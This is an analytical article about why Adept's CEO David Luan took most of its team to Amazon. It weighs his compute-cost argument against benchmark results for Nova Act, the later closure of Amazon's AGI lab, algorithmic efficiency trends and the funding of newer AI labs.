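Under Brock, Adept said it would work "with partners to bring agentic capabilities to their products and tools". This was another change of plan, as Luan had wanted Adept to control the whole product. The smaller company now seemed willing to supply part of other companies' products.

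The only substantial sign of Adept's work after the deal is its August 2024 post on Adept Workflow Language. Besides the sales examples, the post included a workflow for copying patient information from a PDF into a record, according to 4o4-ai's summary. It was still the newest research post on Adept's blog in October 2025. The company may have kept serving customers quietly, but it does not seem to have announced new funding, another large model or a closure.

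## Luan's explanation of why Adept could not stay independent

Luan gave his fullest explanation of the Amazon deal fourteen months later, in August 2025, on The Verge's podcast Decoder (not to be confused with The Decoder, the news site that covered ACT-1). In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked him why he had left Adept with most of its technical team. Luan worked for Amazon by then and was explaining his own decision, so he had reasons to present it well.

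### The compute argument

His answer was conversational, but it comes down to four premises:

1. A lab at the frontier of AI also has to be at the frontier of compute. A lab that isn't has to "pivot" to something completely different.
2. Luan wanted to solve the "four crucial remaining research problems" on the way to AGI. Each would need a "two-digit billion-dollar" cluster, meaning a set of linked AI chips that costs at least $10 billion.
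3. Adept had raised only $450 million.
4. On that kind of budget, Adept could have sold small models to companies, or sent engineers to set up agents on someone else's model. Neither option appealed to him.

Luan therefore wanted to join a company that would "fight all the way to the end". He did not list the four problems, so the second premise is hard to check. He also expected the cost of talent to rise. He guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget, and he went along with Heath's joke that one researcher now cost $450 million.

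Luan's $450 million is a little higher than the $415 million Adept announced, and a chapter heading for the Latent Space interview gives $420 million, but the difference hardly matters here. A single $10 billion cluster would have cost 22 times as much as Adept had ever raised. If the second premise is right, even another funding round as large as all the previous ones together would not have got Adept close. Heath put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2025 at more than $340 billion. Adept's $450 million is about 0.13% of that, though this comparison is less fair because it sets one startup against several giants.

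The fourth premise, unlike the others, is about what Luan wanted. It does not show that an independent business selling agents built on other companies' models would have failed. At most, the argument shows that Adept could not both stay independent and do the research he cared about. That is a good reason for a researcher to leave, but a weaker one for the company to give up its independence, since its investors and customers may have been happy with a less ambitious Adept.

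Heath also asked whether Luan had foreseen the rising costs when he made the deal, and Luan said they were "one of the biggest drivers". His public statements from the time partly support this. In March 2024 he told Latent Space that he expected the largest companies to spend more on compute, but he gave this as a reason for Adept to sell a complete product instead of a model. He may have changed his mind before leaving for Amazon three months later, or he may have had doubts in March that a chief executive would not share on a podcast.

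### What he told Redpoint six months earlier

In February 2025, on a podcast run by the venture firm Redpoint, Luan was less sure that startups were at a disadvantage. In Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), the host asked whether a company like Adept could succeed if it started now, or whether the big labs and cloud companies would win. Luan said he had "a huge amount of uncertainty" about it. When the host suggested that startups might bridge the gap between what models can do and what people want to use, Luan was "pretty sure" they would, though he admitted he was biased and wanted it to happen. He thought knowing and owning the customer would matter more than "simply controlling this artifact that many other labs will have".

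This is close to a business case for one of the options Luan later told Heath he hadn't wanted. The two interviews are consistent, because he could have thought it was a good business for someone else.

He also said Adept had trained its own models because, when it started, the best open models were poor and no language model could take in images. He compared this to starting an internet company in 2000 and having to commission your own chips. By mid-2024, when a startup could rent a model that read screens, that reason had mostly gone. Adept's largest expense, training models, was therefore partly a result of starting early.

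Luan also came to think that an early technical lead was worth less than he had once believed. He used to expect the lab that was best at text to win at multimodal models, then at reasoning and then at agents. But he told Unsupervised Learning that in practice he had seen "so little compounding". If he was right, much of Adept's spending on getting ahead did not give it a lasting advantage, and spending more might not have either.

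### "Normcore agents"

Luan told Heath that Adept and Amazon had both pursued "normcore agents", a term borrowed from a fashion for deliberately plain clothes. He meant agents that complete dull, low-level workflows correctly more than 99% of the time, rather than impressive ones that work one time in three.

Amazon's version was Nova Act, a model and developer tools for building agents that work in a web browser. Amazon unveiled it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December through its cloud business, AWS, according to GeekWire. Its customers included Hertz and 1Password. Luan told Heath that the travel company Navan used it for bookings behind the scenes, and that some companies had automated 93-step software tests with a single script. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant used the same technology to find a plumber through the website Thumbtack.

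Luan said several businesses were seeing over 95% reliability with Nova Act, compared with an average of about 60% for other agents. Adept and Luan had given almost the same two numbers in 2023 and 2024. It would be odd if neither side had improved since, so these are probably rules of thumb more than measurements. Luan did not say how often the 93-step tests succeeded. If the steps were independent, a 95% success rate would require each one to work about 99.94% of the time.

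Some outside evidence comes from REAL, a test in which agents carry out tasks on copies of well-known websites and a program checks the result. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's published data, Nova Act 1.0 succeeded in 63.5% of its attempts and ranked eighth of 44 systems. Anthropic's computer-use agent scored 72.7%, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model came first with 74.7%. When he left Amazon, Luan said that Nova Act had reached the top of the REAL leaderboard. That could also be true, since rankings change, the Stanford data may cover an older version, and the systems may not all have attempted the same tasks.

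A score of 63.5% on REAL doesn't disprove the 95% either. A customer's workflow is a single job that engineers have adjusted until it works, while REAL tests the agent on many unfamiliar jobs. But Luan was comparing his best customers with other companies' average results. On REAL, where the conditions are more alike, Nova Act's lead over Anthropic's agent disappears. His 60% for rivals looks about right for its time. Aigazine, a thin source, reported 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator and 56.3% for an Anthropic agent on a different web test.

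### What happened at Amazon

Luan's lab in San Francisco wanted compute for a particular kind of reinforcement learning. He told Heath that a language model mostly learns to copy what people have written, and so never learns what its own actions will lead to. To fix this, the lab built what it called gyms:

- Engineers make a simulated version of a work program, such as accounting software or a medical records system.
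- The model proposes a goal inside the simulation and tries to reach it.
- The system determines whether the attempt worked, for example whether the model calculated the depreciation correctly.
- Successful attempts earn a reward.

Each attempt requires running a large model through a long task, and the lab wanted to do this across a huge number of gyms. This helps explain why Luan thought a few hundred million dollars would not go far. He expected a breakthrough for agents comparable to GPT in less than a year.

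He left six months later, in February 2026. He wrote on LinkedIn that Amazon had offered him more areas to run, but that with AGI "so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quoted him as leaving "to cook up something new". He does not seem to have announced what it is since. Prasad, who had brought him in, had left at the end of 2025. Peter DeSantis, who also ran Amazon's chip and quantum computing work, had taken over the AGI group.

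On 22 July 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon was cutting jobs in its AGI team, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Trims AGI Team to Focus on Core Initiatives*. Amazon then confirmed that it was closing the San Francisco site. GeekWire reported that the lab had about 80 people at its peak and that more than a dozen of the staff from Adept had already left.

The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* interpreted the closure as a retreat from a frontier AI race Amazon had never led. Business Insider's *Amazon overhauls its AI strategy, winding down most flagship models* (2026) went further. Amazon said it was "sharpening our focus" and that Nova Act would stay on sale. It also said its research on frontier models would continue under Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had joined in 2024. The closure therefore ended Luan's lab but not all of Amazon's work on large models or agents.

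Amazon could afford a $10 billion cluster. CRN reported that the company planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, although this also covered things like robots and satellites. The cluster would be 5% of that total. But Luan did not control how Amazon spent its money, and neither he nor Amazon has said how much compute his lab received. Amazon's biggest investment in frontier models went to an outside company, Anthropic. GeekWire put that investment at up to $8 billion in February 2026, and by July The Next Web put it at tens of billions.

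These events count against Luan's conclusion that joining Amazon was the way to get the research done. They don't weaken his first three premises, since the research may still have needed clusters that only a tech giant could buy. GeekWire reported that AWS was meanwhile spending $1 billion to place its engineers with businesses building agents. That is close to the work Luan had said he didn't want Adept to do.

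### How much compute the frontier takes

The strongest evidence against the first premise comes from Anthropic, one of the labs with the most compute. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the recent growth in what models can do had come from better algorithms rather than extra compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

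A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, or about a third of what Adept raised. This covers only the final training run and excludes staff, failed runs and the experiments through which a lab finds better algorithms. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Luan was talking about research problems, not single training runs, so the two men largely agree on this point.

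Better algorithms also make it cheaper to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion in compute today would cost $450 million in about 21 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times, which would shorten this to between nine and thirteen months.

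A delay like that matters a great deal to a lab that wants to be first, but much less to a company that processes invoices if last year's best model can already do the job. Luan had made a similar point to Redpoint, saying that each new level of ability needs a smarter model, while the levels below it become so cheap that they are almost a commodity.

However, a small lab may not be able to find the better algorithms by itself. Davidson (2026) explained in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements have little or no effect in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. A lab without a large cluster could test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. This is probably the best support for Luan's first premise, because it means that algorithmic progress also depends on compute.

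The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Despite US limits on the chips it could buy, it trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI. At $2 an hour, the final run would cost under $6 million, again excluding the cost of the research behind it.

Using DeepSeek as an example, Luan told Heath that newcomers get a chance each time the field changes how it trains models, because the established labs have to throw away much of their earlier work. He thought agents would be the next such change and could bring Amazon to the frontier. But Adept had worked on agents since 2022, so it should have had the same opening, which is in tension with his argument that it could not stay independent. He would presumably answer that Amazon could bring both the new method and the scale, but then success depends mostly on compute, and the opening for newcomers is fairly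 small.

### Other ways to stay independent

Luan's list of alternatives left out the route that OpenAI and Anthropic took. Both accepted very large sums from bigger companies, mainly Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic, and remained separate companies with their own research. Their growth supports Luan's point about the cost of frontier AI but weakens his argument about independence. Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Adept. But backers were choosing between labs, and by 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had leading models and growing sales, while Adept had reportedly struggled to win major customers.

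Investors have since put more money into new labs than Adept ever raised. Fortune (2026) described a wave of "neolabs", young companies that hope to reach the frontier with new methods. Sara Hooker, who founded one of them, Adaption Labs, said improvements would no longer come from just building larger models. Humans& was three months old and had about 20 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that his company, AMI, was even younger. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relayed from the Financial Times in December. The largest sum went to Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company for engineering physical products, according to Stanciuc's *Bezos's Prometheus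 raises $12B at $41B valuation* (2026).

| Company | Money raised | Share of a $10 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Adept, all rounds to 2023 | $415 million | 4% |
| Humans&, January 2026 | $480 million | 5% |
| AMI, March 2026 | $1.03 billion | 10% |
| Discovery Loop, December 2026 | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| Prometheus, June 2026 | $12 billion | 120% |

Only Prometheus, which is backed by one of the world's richest people, could buy even one cluster of the size Luan described. The founders of the other companies must either disagree with Luan about what research costs or expect to raise far more later. It is too early to know whether they are right. Luan also could not have counted on raising this much money in 2024.

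Adept's other option was to stop training large models and build its agent on someone else's. WebTactix, an agent built on DeepSeek's V3.2 model, ranks first in Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* for WebArena, a test of 812 tasks on copies of websites. It scored 74.3%. Steel.dev sells browser tools for agents and has an interest in the field, but the result suggests that a team can compete on browser tasks without training its own frontier model.

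A high score does not guarantee a viable business, though. A company that builds on a rented model depends on a supplier that can raise its prices or launch a competing agent, and Adept would still have had to fit its product to each customer. Renting would at least have removed Adept's largest expense. The smaller Adept that Luan left behind did stop training bigger models, but it had lost most of its technical team, so its quiet years since then are a poor guide to how the full company would have done.
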